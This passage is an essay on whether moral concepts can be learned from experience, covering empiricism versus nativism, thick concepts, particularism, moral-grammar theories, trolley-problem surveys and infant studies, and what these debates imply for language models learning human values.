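# Can moral concepts be learned from experience, and what would that mean for teaching AI human values?

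## What it would mean to learn moral concepts from experience

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. If someone asks a model trained only on text whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary without permission, it will almost certainly say yes. It will probably mention privacy and trust, and it may add that the case is different if the friend is missing and the diary could show where they are. No programmer wrote a rule about diaries, so whatever lets the model answer came from training.

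Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries over whether people get their concepts from experience. Moral and other evaluative concepts ("wrong", "cruel", "fair") are an especially hard case, because nobody can see wrongness the way they can see a physical object. The philosopher Mark Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, lists "good" and "bad" with "cause" as examples of concepts that seem to go beyond anything the senses provide. The dispute now has practical importance because companies build AI systems that advise people and act for them, and people hope these systems will behave well partly because they expect them to pick up human values from human writing.

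### Two views about what is inborn

Empiricism about concepts is the view that people acquire concepts from experience, using domain-general learning abilities, which are not specific to any subject matter. Memory, for example, can store a face, a recipe or an insult. A domain-specific ability responds only to a narrow range of inputs. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) gives the example of an inborn prey detector that responds only to flies and only makes the tongue dart out. Nativists think people are born with many domain-specific abilities, though rarely any that narrow. Nativism about morality is the view that people are born with some knowledge, rules or learning mechanisms specific to morality.

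Nativists and empiricists agree that people learn. Margolis and Laurence (2024), nativists who prefer the word "rationalist", say in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* that the two sides disagree about what is in the "acquisition base". This is everything in a person's psychology that the person did not learn and that all later concept learning starts from. Empiricists think it contains little beyond sensory and motor representations and general learning mechanisms. Nativists think it also contains abstract representations and mechanisms for particular subjects. So a nativist about morality need not hold that babies have the concept "wrong". They could hold that babies have an inborn habit of attention, rule of thumb or kind of motivation, so long as it is specific to moral matters.

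Cain points out that the answer can also differ from one subject to the next. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues for six inborn systems of "core knowledge", for objects, places, number, the forms of things, agents and social beings. Morality is not among them, so someone could accept all six and still think that children learn right and wrong through general learning abilities. An older list by Laurence and Margolis, which Buckner quotes, is much longer and includes norms and morality.

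Hardly any empiricist has believed that the mind starts with no structure at all, and the slogan that it is a blank slate has mostly confused matters. Buckner remarks that a thing with no structure would learn nothing however much stimulation it got. The psychologist Gary Marcus turns this into a taunt in *5 myths about learning and innateness*: "unless you believe in magic, you are already, like it or not, a nativist". Locke's blank page was blank only of ideas, and he took it for granted that people are born with memory and the power to combine ideas once they have some. Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour by conditioning, had to assume inborn needs, reflexes and biases of attention before any conditioning could begin. If accepting some inborn structure is enough to make a person a nativist, then everyone is one and the word no longer distinguishes two sides. Nativists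 and empiricists still disagree about how much of that structure is specific to particular subjects.

### Buckner's moderate empiricism

Buckner's own position starts from there. A mind, or a machine that is to resemble one, begins with several general faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, and with no inborn ideas. Knowledge of particular subjects comes later, when the faculties go to work on experience. Buckner calls this the "new empiricist DoGMA", for domain-general modular architecture. Hume had held that our simple ideas are copies of sense impressions. Buckner loosens this: the mind gets its simple concepts by transforming impressions in systematic ways, with operations that nothing has tied in advance to faces, tribes or any other topic. (Empathy is on the list of faculties too, which matters a good deal once the topic is morality.)

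A dispute about the board game Go helps clarify what the view allows. Researchers at DeepMind described their champion Go program's algorithm as a blank slate. Marcus objected that they had given it a tree search, a procedure for exploring where possible moves lead, and had tuned parts of the network to the game before training began. Buckner accepts the tree search because the same procedure would be useful in many other domains, but the tuning is more suspect.

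Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, seems to support this position. For decades, much of AI research took a more nativist approach, in which programmers wrote knowledge about a subject into the machine as explicit rules. Networks with generic, layered operations then learned to do many things that those systems had kept failing to do. Language is the most striking case, since the linguist Noam Chomsky had made grammar the leading example for nativism. According to *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025), language models learn complex features of syntax that researchers used to cite as evidence for innate structure, and some do so from roughly human amounts of language, although most read far more than any child hears.

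It is less clear how much this tells us about human minds. Buckner says such a network shows at least that a system built on empiricist lines can extract this kind of knowledge from that kind of data. Buckner also hopes that some networks share enough abstract structure with the brain to show how people actually do it. Rothschild is more cautious in *The New Associationism* (2026). One learning method now works across vision, language and games, but Rothschild argues that this does not show that it works in people without inborn biases specific to each subject, and that it leaves the evidence from infants for such biases unchanged. Rothschild does think these successes undermine an old argument for nativism, that much must be innate because nobody has a workable account of how it could be learned. This limited conclusion seems right. In their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning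 to Rational Machines* (2025), Bruce Rushing and Daniel Herrmann object that Buckner never states the DoGMA formally, which makes it hard to derive predictions that could count against it.

### How developers train a language model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the network receives enormous quantities of text and predicts pieces of it, usually the next word or part of a word. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "When Anna found out that he had read her diary, she felt betrayed." Given everything up to "felt", the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. The next word in the novel is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. A formula called the loss function measures how far off the prediction was. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how to change each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the error,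 and makes those changes. This makes "betrayed" slightly more probable after words like those. The process is repeated an immense number of times with other text.

The procedure makes the same kind of adjustment for text about morality as for recipes and football reports. But people write constantly about what they resent, forgive, admire and feel guilty about, and a network that has captured the patterns in those reactions will predict such text better than one that has not. This is the only way a network learns anything about morality during pretraining. Calling it learning from "experience" stretches the word, because the empiricists had sense impressions in mind, and a model that trains only on text has just a written record of other people's experience.

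The second stage is fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as part of "post-training". Developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good replies to questions. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that fit people's preferences and penalises those that do not, making the model more likely to produce the rewarded kind. The answer about the diary therefore reflects both the habits of everyone whose writing went into pretraining and the preferences of the much smaller group who shaped the feedback.

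Value learning is any method that derives an AI system's aims from data about what people value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one form, and another tries to infer people's values from their choices. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) recall that until recently most people expected moral understanding in machines to need something special: a moral theory written out in code, values inferred from human choices, or some undiscovered counterpart of the way children learn morality. They write that ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning, though that qualification is broad.

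### Four things "learning human values" can mean

People who say that an AI system has learned human values may mean any of four achievements, and the diary case shows how the four differ.

In the least demanding sense, a system has learned a moral concept if it can predict people's moral judgments. It can predict, for example, that most people will call it wrong to read a friend's diary, and that fewer will if the friend is in danger. An anthropologist can do this for a community whose morality she does not share at all. Predicting well means getting facts about people right, and one has to specify which people.

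A competent judge also handles new cases, and does so because of the considerations that bear on them. For example, the friend may have died and left the diary to the reader, or the "diary" may be a shared travel diary or a public blog. A system that responds to privacy, consent and what is at stake should judge these cases correctly, but one that has merely linked the words "read", "diary" and "without permission" to the word "wrong" might not. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes from Haas and colleagues the distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Performance can closely resemble competence, which is why the difference has become an issue for anyone designing tests. Zhu and Lazar break the reasoning involved into the abilities to spot the morally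 relevant facts, see what considerations they give rise to, weigh those considerations against each other, and recommend an action that fits the weighing.

A system could learn to apply moral concepts correctly and still not act on its judgements. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to plan a surprise party for a friend, and the agent has access to a shared drive where the friend keeps a private journal. Reading the journal would make the task much easier. If asked, the agent would say that reading it is wrong, but whether the agent reads it depends on motivation, meaning whether its moral judgements govern what it does. For a machine, this need not involve any feeling, as long as the judgement reliably shapes the action. Some writers include motivation in "competence", so the term is ambiguous. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it mainly for the capacity to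 judge well, and adds that if competence also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

A further standard is correctness, which means being right about what is good. A system that learned from a society in which husbands routinely opened their wives' letters, and nearly everyone approved, might predict that society's judgements perfectly, give the reasons its members would give, and act accordingly. It would still be wrong if the practice was wrong. Our own values may be mistaken too. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that, roughly, evolution shaped our moral beliefs for reasons unrelated to their truth. If these arguments are sound, human values need drastic revision, and a faithful copy of present values would include their mistakes.

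### The optimistic argument

The argument for expecting trained AI systems to take on human values is seldom stated in full. Buckner's empiricism provides material for the first part, and Zhu and Lazar's view of what ordinary training has achieved supports the middle. When the model GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and keep within moral constraints pretty well, many people asked whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, should now think value alignment easier than they had thought. Matthew Barnett takes up that question in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He makes a claim about how hard human values are to specify, and leaves open whether an AI system would care about them. The full argument, which goes further, has the following steps, each listed with the achievement it needs.

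1. General learning abilities can acquire moral concepts from experience, without inborn moral knowledge. This needs competence. A learner that could only forecast how other people use the word "wrong" would not have the concept in the way those people do.
2. Neural networks that learn by gradient descent have general learning abilities of the required kind. This is a claim about machinery and names no achievement of its own, but the abilities have to be good enough to produce competence.
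3. Human writing, together with the feedback people give during fine-tuning, contains enough of the right experience. For prediction, the record only has to show what people judge. The argument needs competence, so the record must also show why they judge as they do, or at least let a learner work it out.
4. So language models that train on this material will acquire moral concepts and apply them to new cases for the right reasons. This is competence again, now as a conclusion about actual systems.
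5. Training can turn what a system has learned about values into what it aims at. This needs motivation.
6. The values in the human record are close enough to the right ones that a system acting on them will act well. This needs correctness.
7. So trained AI systems will absorb human values, and will do good by acting on them. The first half needs competence and motivation, and someone who wants only that much can leave out step 6. The second half needs correctness as well.

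## Evaluative words, exceptions and fine moral distinctions

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that a learner can acquire moral concepts from experience using general learning abilities. How plausible this is depends on what the learner would have to acquire, which is much more than a list of what people approve and disapprove of.

### Thin and thick concepts

Someone who calls an act "bad" evaluates it but says almost nothing else about it. The act could be a theft, a lie or a badly timed joke. "Selfish" also evaluates, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out, an act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. Philosophers call concepts like "good", "bad" and "wrong" thin. Thick concepts, such as "selfish", "cruel" and "generous", both evaluate and describe. The term "thick concept" comes from a 1985 book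 by Bernard Williams. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Williams thought that these concepts guide action and that whether they apply depends on facts about the world. For example, if a joke is cruel, that is usually a reason not to tell it, and whether it is cruel depends on the joke and the people listening.

Thin concepts are hard to learn because they have so little descriptive content. People call knives, essays and neighbours "good", and a learner has to tell these kinds of goodness apart. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some language models confuse them. Its test sentences vary the moral worth of an act separately from the number of grammatical mistakes. One reports a kidney donation in perfect English, and another reads "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes".

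To learn a thick concept, a learner needs both the description and the evaluation. The philosopher Pekka Väyrynen argues that the evaluation may not be part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates this view with the word "lewd". Because mostly people who disapprove of sexually explicit things call them "lewd", anyone who chooses that word implies disapproval. If Väyrynen is right, a learner could pick up the attitude by noticing who uses the word and when.

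### Same outcome, different verdict

Moral concepts involve more than vocabulary, because people also judge acts differently when the results are the same. Joshua May's *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (2014) reviews the experiments on this.

Some moral distinctions depend on whether an act was intended or accidental. In one scenario, Grace puts a white powder in a friend's coffee. She believes it is sugar in some versions and poison in others, and she may be right or wrong in each. People judged Grace mainly by what she believed. They tended to call the act wrong if she thought she was poisoning her friend, even when the powder was sugar, and permissible if she killed the friend by an innocent mistake. But a learner cannot conclude that accidents always excuse an act, because people tend to condemn incest even when it is accidental.

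Other experiments compare doing harm with allowing it. In one pair of cases, James poisons one person to save five others, while Robert saves five by withholding an antidote from one person, who then dies. People consistently judge actively harming someone as worse, though sometimes only slightly. Many of these pairs also differ in whether the agent makes bodily contact with the victim, so the difference between acting and not acting may not fully explain these judgments.

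The best-known cases contrast harm as a means with harm as a side effect. A runaway train is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person as a side effect of saving the five. In Footbridge, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, using his body as the means of saving them. In a study with thousands of participants, 85% approved of turning the train and 12% approved of pushing the man.

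Pushing someone also takes physical force, so researchers devised a more closely matched pair of cases. In both, the bystander can turn the train towards a large man on a side track. In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and only the man's body keeps the train from reaching the five. In Man-in-Front, a heavy object behind him would stop the train anyway. Turning the train was approved by 56% of people in Loop and 72% in Man-in-Front, a far smaller gap than in the earlier pair, and a later experiment with versions closely modelled on these cases found no significant difference. Studies using other cases find that people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, but the effect is often small.

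So anyone asking how people could have learned this distinction should first check how firmly they hold it. May suggests that many of these factors, perhaps all, matter because they affect how involved the agent is in bringing about the harm. If so, a learner might need one idea, the agent's degree of involvement, instead of several separate rules. Other theorists, however, think people have a richer "moral grammar" of unspoken principles.

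A learner also has to handle justified exceptions to rules. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) describes a case in which someone breaks a promise, which seems wrong. The act seems right once we learn that it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again once we learn that many more people died as a result.

Exceptions work in different ways, too. If someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch because they are driving an injured stranger to hospital, the promise still counts for something, and they should apologise. A promise made at gunpoint may not count at all. Bluffing at poker deceives people, but the rule against deception has no point in a game where deception is part of the fun. A learner that had memorised only the verdicts would label all three cases "fine" without knowing that the reasons differ, and would probably misjudge harder cases.

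### Does cruelty have a shape?

All this assumes that there is a pattern to learn. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell suggested that people who don't share the evaluative outlook behind a concept might find no such pattern. There may be no neutral way to say what groups cruel acts together, however many of them we list in neutral terms. Philosophers now call this idea shapelessness.

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects examples that make it attractive to think no neutral pattern unites the things an evaluative word applies to. Margaret Little observes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap is not. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing chocolate to a child who desperately wants it may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing the chocolate may be kinder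 after all if someone has just hurt her feelings. Debbie Roberts argues that if a neutral pattern existed, an outsider could learn to apply the word as insiders do without engaging with their evaluations, which Roberts finds implausible. If Roberts is right, a neural network would have difficulty learning such words, because it presumably starts outside every evaluative outlook.

The weak version of this claim, however, is only that knowing what "cruel" means does not supply a neutral formula for it. That is easy to accept, and someone might still find a pattern by studying the cases. The strong version is that there is no neutral similarity to find. Only the strong version is a problem for the outsider, and Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against the idea.

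Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the strong version must be false. A child hears "cruel" applied to a finite number of acts and then applies it to new ones, mostly in agreement with other speakers. The child must have learned to recognise something that the old and new cases share. Since moral judgments respond to descriptive information, as they do with the broken promise, what the cases share must be among the descriptive facts. Otherwise the agreement would have no explanation. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), which offers a limited defence of shapelessness, discusses another of their arguments, that a word applies to things because of how those things are.

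A defender of McDowell can answer that cruel acts have their cruelty in common, and that children learn to see it as they grow into the outlook. But a child still has to recognize cruelty from things like kicks, tears and missing invitations. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some other way. This guarantees some pattern, even if it is only a huge list describing every possible cruel act in neutral terms. Nobody could learn that list, so according to the argument from finite learners, there must be a much more compact pattern.

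### Dancy's answer

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on moral principles. Particularism rests on the idea that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. Wiping someone's brow is considerate, but that is hardly a reason to wipe the brow of a torturer at work. *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) addresses the objection that people learn moral concepts from instances, and that only someone who believes in principles can allow the similarities between instances that this learning requires. Dancy replies that the inference is unsound.

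Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Particularism*, explains what experience might teach instead. Competent English speakers understand "and" in "two and two make four", in "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and in an indignant "And what do you think you are doing?" to a child who should be in bed. Dancy thinks no core meaning unites these uses. Speakers know a range of contributions the word can make, and new ones do not confuse them. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences it can make to a situation. Past cases show what might matter in a new case but do not settle whether it does.

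Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, reply that such a skill could work only if morality were orderly enough, with a finite number of considerations and a finite number of conditions that determine, in regular ways, when each consideration matters. Some of their critics answer that moral skill may fail in completely new circumstances.

Dancy's answer works well against principles that a person could write down, but less well against patterns in general. A speaker can understand a new use of "and" because of some state of their finite brain, which earlier uses have shaped. Language models also handle "and" without having been given a definition. Väyrynen adds that the difficulty of defining "cruel" is ordinary. Even "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to analyse in independent terms, yet people learn both words early. The lack of a neutral definition is therefore poor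 evidence that a concept is unlearnable.

### Churchland's prototypes

In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland describes how a brain could learn such a pattern without rules. A simple network that recognises emotions in faces illustrates the idea. Its 4,096 input cells register a picture, 327,680 connections carry the signals to a middle layer of 80 cells, and a last layer of five cells represents five emotions. The network learns by adjusting the strengths of its connections until happy faces produce one typical pattern of activity in the middle layer and angry faces another. These patterns serve as prototypes, and the network classifies a new face by its closest prototype. Churchland thinks people recognise theft, kindness and betrayal in much the same way.

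A toy example with invented numbers shows how this might work for "cruel". Suppose a learner has encountered four acts and scores each from 0 to 10 on three features.

| Act | Hurt caused | Wish to hurt | Benefit to the one hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog (cruel) | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Mocking a stammer (cruel) | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Spinal tap (not cruel) | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| Pulling out a splinter (not cruel) | 4 | 0 | 9 |

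Averaging each pair gives a prototype of cruelty at (7, 9, 0) and one of painful help at (6, 0, 9). The learner can classify a new case by finding the nearest prototype, without a rule for that kind of case. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on the three features. For example, the day before a talent show, a woman tells her friend that he cannot sing, because she wants to spare him a humiliation. This might score (6, 1, 7), which is about 10.7 from cruelty and 2.2 from painful help, so the learner classifies the remark as painful help. If she knows that he sings beautifully and wants to see him cry, the same words might score (6, 8, 0). That is 1.4 from cruelty and 12.0 from painful help, so the learner classifies the remark as cruelty.

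The forgotten party invitation is harder to classify. At (5, 0, 0), it is almost equally far from cruelty (9.2) and painful help (9.1). A learner that kept hearing people call such omissions cruel would have to add a prototype or find better features.

Churchland also uses prototypes to explain moral mistakes and disagreements. A pupil sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael, thinks it is theft and tells Johnny off. If Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, the pupil has applied the wrong prototype. On this view, arguments about abortion are largely about whether an early fetus is more like a cluster of cells or a defenceless person.

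The evidence against rules is mixed. Churchland describes an aunt who lost all capacity for language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. This is one family's recollection, and the aunt had learned morality long before the stroke. It suggests that people can use moral knowledge without being able to state it, but people also use grammar this way, and grammar may well follow rules.

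It is also unclear whether prototypes favour particularism. Dancy has suggested that neural networks might show how people classify cases without principles, but Marcello Guarini, who trained small networks to sort moral cases, raises doubts about this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*. Guarini treats short standards, each naming one consideration for or against an act, as attempts to spell out the dimensions along which cases resemble each other. The columns of the toy table fit that description fairly well.

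### Learning from people inside the outlook

A weakness of the toy table is that its third column already gives the learner part of the outlook, since what counts as a benefit to someone is itself an evaluative question. Language models get the same kind of help on an enormous scale, because they learn from writing by people who already use words like "cruel". Churchland's learners instead pick up their prototypes by living among others, and Churchland thinks even wolves and chimpanzees have a moral order that needs no language.

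Suppose such a model applies "cruel" to new cases just as competent speakers do. This is plausible, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models often respond to moral scenarios in human-like ways. The model would still not be Roberts's impossible outsider, who was supposed to apply the word correctly without engaging with insiders' evaluations. Its training text is full of those evaluations. People write "poor thing" and "how could she" around the acts they call cruel. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen's *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* uses modifiers such as "truly" and "really" to tell evaluative adjectives like "courageous" and "awful" from descriptive ones like "narrow", and a network that predicts text can use the same clues.

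The model's success would therefore not refute strong shapelessness, because the pattern it found might depend entirely on evaluative language. A fairer test would take a learner trained on text without such language, give it neutral descriptions of acts with some labelled "cruel", and check whether it sorted the rest correctly. It is hard to see how anyone could assemble the training text, because it would also have to exclude words such as "tease", "insult" and "neglect", which would leave few stories.

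This matters less for the optimistic argument than it might seem, because children don't learn "cruel" from neutral descriptions either. They hear a parent say it in a shocked voice. If a model correctly applies thick words like "cruel" to new cases, then written text contains enough of a community's outlook for a general learner to predict how its members will use those words. Showing that the model is competent with the concept takes more evidence, because it might be relying on the words that usually surround "cruel" and ignoring the suffering. One test is to describe a cruel act in cheerful, approving prose, or a spinal tap in the vocabulary of torture, and see whether the model's judgment depends on the act or the tone.

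Even a model that passed would have learned how its writers apply the concept, and Väyrynen points out that insiders can be wrong about what their own words apply to.

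## The argument that moral knowledge is partly innate

Parents tell children to share, to say sorry and not to hit. They don't explain that harm used as a means is worse than harm that comes as a side effect, and most couldn't if they tried. Yet many adults judge trolley cases as though they knew a rule like this. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, thinks that people know it the way they know the grammar of their first language, and that part of this knowledge is inborn.

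The comparison goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1971 that describing our sense of justice might be like describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. English speakers say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" but never "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, note that children follow this rule without being taught it. Chomsky's explanation was that children start with principles common to all human languages, plus some parameters that the language around them sets.

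In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke applied Chomsky's questions about language to morality: what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it and how they use it. On this view, all children start with the same moral principles, and their culture sets the parameters. For example, every culture generally forbids killing, but cultures differ over the exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* therefore treats the theory as a hybrid of innate and cultural factors.

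### From a scenario to a verdict

Mikhail's theory describes how the mind gets from hearing a story to reaching a verdict. One example is the Loop case, which involves a bystander, Ned, and a train that only a large man's body can keep from reaching five people.

The mind first puts the events in order. Ned throws the switch, the train turns, hits the man and slows down, and the five get away. Then the mind works out what causes what. The collision kills the man and slows the train. Next the mind marks the man's death as a bad effect and the survival of the five as a good one.

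The story doesn't state Ned's intentions, so the mind has to infer them. It assumes that people act for the good effects unless something suggests otherwise, so it takes saving the five to be Ned's goal. Effects on the causal path from the switch to that goal are means, and effects that branch off the path are side effects. The collision is therefore a means, but the man's death is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if he survived the blow.

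This is why Mikhail's rules cover battery, the legal term for harmful contact without the victim's consent, as well as killing. One rule forbids intentional battery. Another is the principle of double effect, an old idea in moral philosophy that an otherwise wrong act may be permissible if the harm is only a foreseen side effect of bringing about a greater good. Ned needs the train to hit the man, so his act does not meet this condition and is forbidden under the rules.

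In the Man-in-Front case, a bystander called Oscar also throws a switch, and the same number of people die as in Ned's case. But the heavy object on the track means that Oscar's plan would work even if the man were not there, whereas Ned's plan depends on the man. The collision is therefore a side effect of Oscar's plan, and the verdict changes to "permissible".

The theory holds that the mind does all this quickly and unconsciously, and that a few rules can cover endless cases because they apply to agents, intentions and harms of any kind. Hauser and colleagues compare a mother who gratuitously hits her three-year-old son with a three-year-old who gratuitously hits his mother. The two cases contain the same elements, as do "John kisses Mary" and "Mary kisses John", but we judge them differently because the elements are arranged differently.

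### What the trolley surveys found

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), including Mikhail, put these cases to visitors to the Moral Sense Test website. About 5,000 people from 120 countries took part, most from English-speaking countries. Each person judged three dilemmas and a control case in which nobody had to die, and the researchers excluded the 2.7% who chose a death anyway. The main comparison used only the first dilemma each person saw, so that nobody could adjust later answers to match earlier ones.

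By that count, 89% approved of turning the train in Switch and 11% approved of pushing the man in Footbridge. The same survey found 56% approval for Loop and 72% for Man-in-Front, the closely matched pair. In Mikhail's own experiments with that pair, the figures were 48% and 62%, a similar gap.

These figures support the grammar less than they first appear to. The rules forbid what Ned does, yet a majority in the large survey approved of it. The theory explains why approval drops by 16 points but not why it stays above half. Linguists usually answer this sort of problem by separating competence, here meaning the knowledge itself, from performance, meaning what people do with it when they are tired, distracted or confused. (The two words are used differently for AI systems.) *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (Mahlmann, 2023) restates the moral grammar view and includes performance errors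 among its basic concepts. That may be fair, but defenders of the view then need an independent way to tell an error from a judgment that follows the rules. Otherwise any percentage would fit the theory. The later experiment that found no significant gap also counts against it.

Hauser and colleagues also asked whether the pattern held across groups of people. The gap between Switch and Footbridge is so large that a dozen people are enough to detect it, so they could test it in 18 nationalities. All showed the gap, although the result for Ireland, with 16 people, fell just short of statistical significance. Reliably detecting the smaller gap in the matched pair takes about 420 people, and no nationality had that many. The groups large enough to test were men, women, several age bands, some levels of education, Protestants, Catholics and people with no religion. The survey's evidence of agreement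 between countries therefore comes from Switch and Footbridge, the pair that is least informative about the principle.

Edmond Awad and colleagues later asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about Switch, Loop and Footbridge. In every country, approval was highest for Switch, lower for Loop and lowest for Footbridge, though the levels varied a good deal. This is better evidence of a shared principle, because the main difference between Switch and Loop is whether saving the five depends on hitting the man, but it doesn't show where the principle comes from.

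Hauser and colleagues also put weight on how few people could justify their judgments. They asked people who had judged two cases differently to explain why, and accepted almost any factual difference between the cases as a sufficient reason. Only 30% gave one for Switch and Footbridge, and 13% for the matched pair. Others wrote things like "It was a gut feeling." Most people can't state what guides these judgments, so parents presumably can't teach it by stating it. But knowledge that people can't state can still be learned. Hauser and colleagues' own example is running to the right spot to catch a baseball, which people get better at with practice.

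### The poverty of the moral stimulus

The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is supposed to close this gap. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Children come to judge new cases by features such as whether the agent meant harm, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect.
2. The evidence they get is thin. It consists mostly of verdicts on particular acts, and adults rarely say which feature of the act made it wrong.
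3. Many rules fit this evidence. A child whose father scolds her for pushing a boy off a swing could conclude that it is wrong to push people, to hurt people, to hurt people on purpose, to hurt people in order to get something, or to do any of this while Dad is watching.
4. Children nevertheless end up with much the same rules as each other.
5. Domain-general learning abilities would give them no reason to prefer those rules to the alternatives.
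6. So the child must start with something specific to morality that narrows the choice.

The swing example shows that no finite set of scoldings points to a single rule, but every kind of learning faces that problem. A child who hears "dog" has to work out whether it means dogs, animals or this particular dog, yet few people conclude that we are born with knowledge of dogs. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about domain-general learning. Shaun Nichols disputes that claim, arguing that ordinary statistical inference favours some rules over others.

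The claim that children get little evidence also looks doubtful for some distinctions. Parents often say "she didn't mean to" and "you did that on purpose", so children hear plenty about intention. They probably hear much less about the distinction between means and side effects, but adults also hold that distinction less firmly. The nativist argument depends on a distinction that people draw reliably and that children hardly ever hear about, and neither of these clearly meets both conditions.

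Even Hauser, Young and Cushman leave open whether a child's surroundings supply enough information to build a moral grammar. In a thesis on moral nativism, Rex (2016) goes further and finds the poverty of the stimulus argument unconvincing when extended from language to morality.

### Babies, helpers and hinderers

If moral knowledge is inborn, some of it might show before anyone has had much chance to teach it. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported what looked like an example. They showed infants aged six and ten months a character, a wooden shape with eyes, that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When offered a choice between the second and third characters, 26 of 28 infants reached for the one that had helped.

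Later attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results, so a consortium called ManyBabies ran a much larger replication, with the methods and analysis registered in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, in the analysis. Among those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants watched characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

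This removes the best-known evidence for moral evaluation in the first year of life, but it does not refute nativism. Some inborn traits, such as teeth, appear late, and infants might show a preference for helpers in a different set-up. But the hill experiment mattered because it seemed to show a moral preference in children before anyone had taught them one. If the preference turns up reliably only at three, say, an empiricist can attribute it to three years of praise, scolding and shared toys. Nativists therefore have to rely much more on the poverty argument.

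Even a successful replication would have been weak evidence for innate moral knowledge, because an infant who reaches for the helper may simply like the look of someone friendly, without thinking that the hinderer did wrong.

### Nativism without a grammar

A nativist need not believe in anything as elaborate as Mikhail's rules. In *Is Morality Innate?*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, a critic of moral nativism, counts a trait as innate if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to it, and he uses animals to illustrate the different kinds. Some innate traits are as rigid as insect behaviour. Others resemble the sex of the blue-headed wrasse, a fish whose largest female turns into a male when the male leader of the harem dies. The environment selects one of only two settings. Still others resemble the song of the starling, which can copy many other birds but does so with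 an ability that evolved for learning songs.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view leaves more room for culture than a moral grammar with parameters does. His Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The best-known list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral Universals* (Bownds, 2007) describes these foundations as innate mechanisms that predispose children to absorb certain virtues. Some foundations protect individuals and others bind a group together. On this view, a child might be ready from birth to react to suffering without having any rule about it. At first a crying sibling sets off the reaction. The people around the child may or may not extend it to strangers or animals, and they supply words such as "cruel".

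Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich go further and argue that culture supplies almost all the content of norms, which they define as rules that require or forbid behaviour whether or not any law or institution backs them. In their model, children have an inborn mechanism that detects signs of a norm in the people around them, identifies what it requires and stores it. Another mechanism then motivates them to comply for its own sake and to punish people who don't. This is similar to the starling example. The model is clearly nativist about norms. But a stored norm could forbid theft, eating pork or wearing shoes in the house, so whether the model is nativist about morality depends on how many of these norms one counts as moral.

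Rex adds a still weaker possibility, that evolved features of the mind merely bias which norms arise and spread. If people already find rotting meat disgusting, a rule against eating it will spread more easily than a rule in favour of eating it. Many empiricists could accept this, since disgust at rotten meat is not moral knowledge.

### Prinz's objections

Prinz thinks morality is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. He compares it to two performances by animals that have no innate talent for them. B. F. Skinner used general-purpose conditioning to train pigeons to play toy pianos. Fleas in a flea circus seem to play catch, but they are knocking the ball away because the trainer has coated it with a chemical they dislike.

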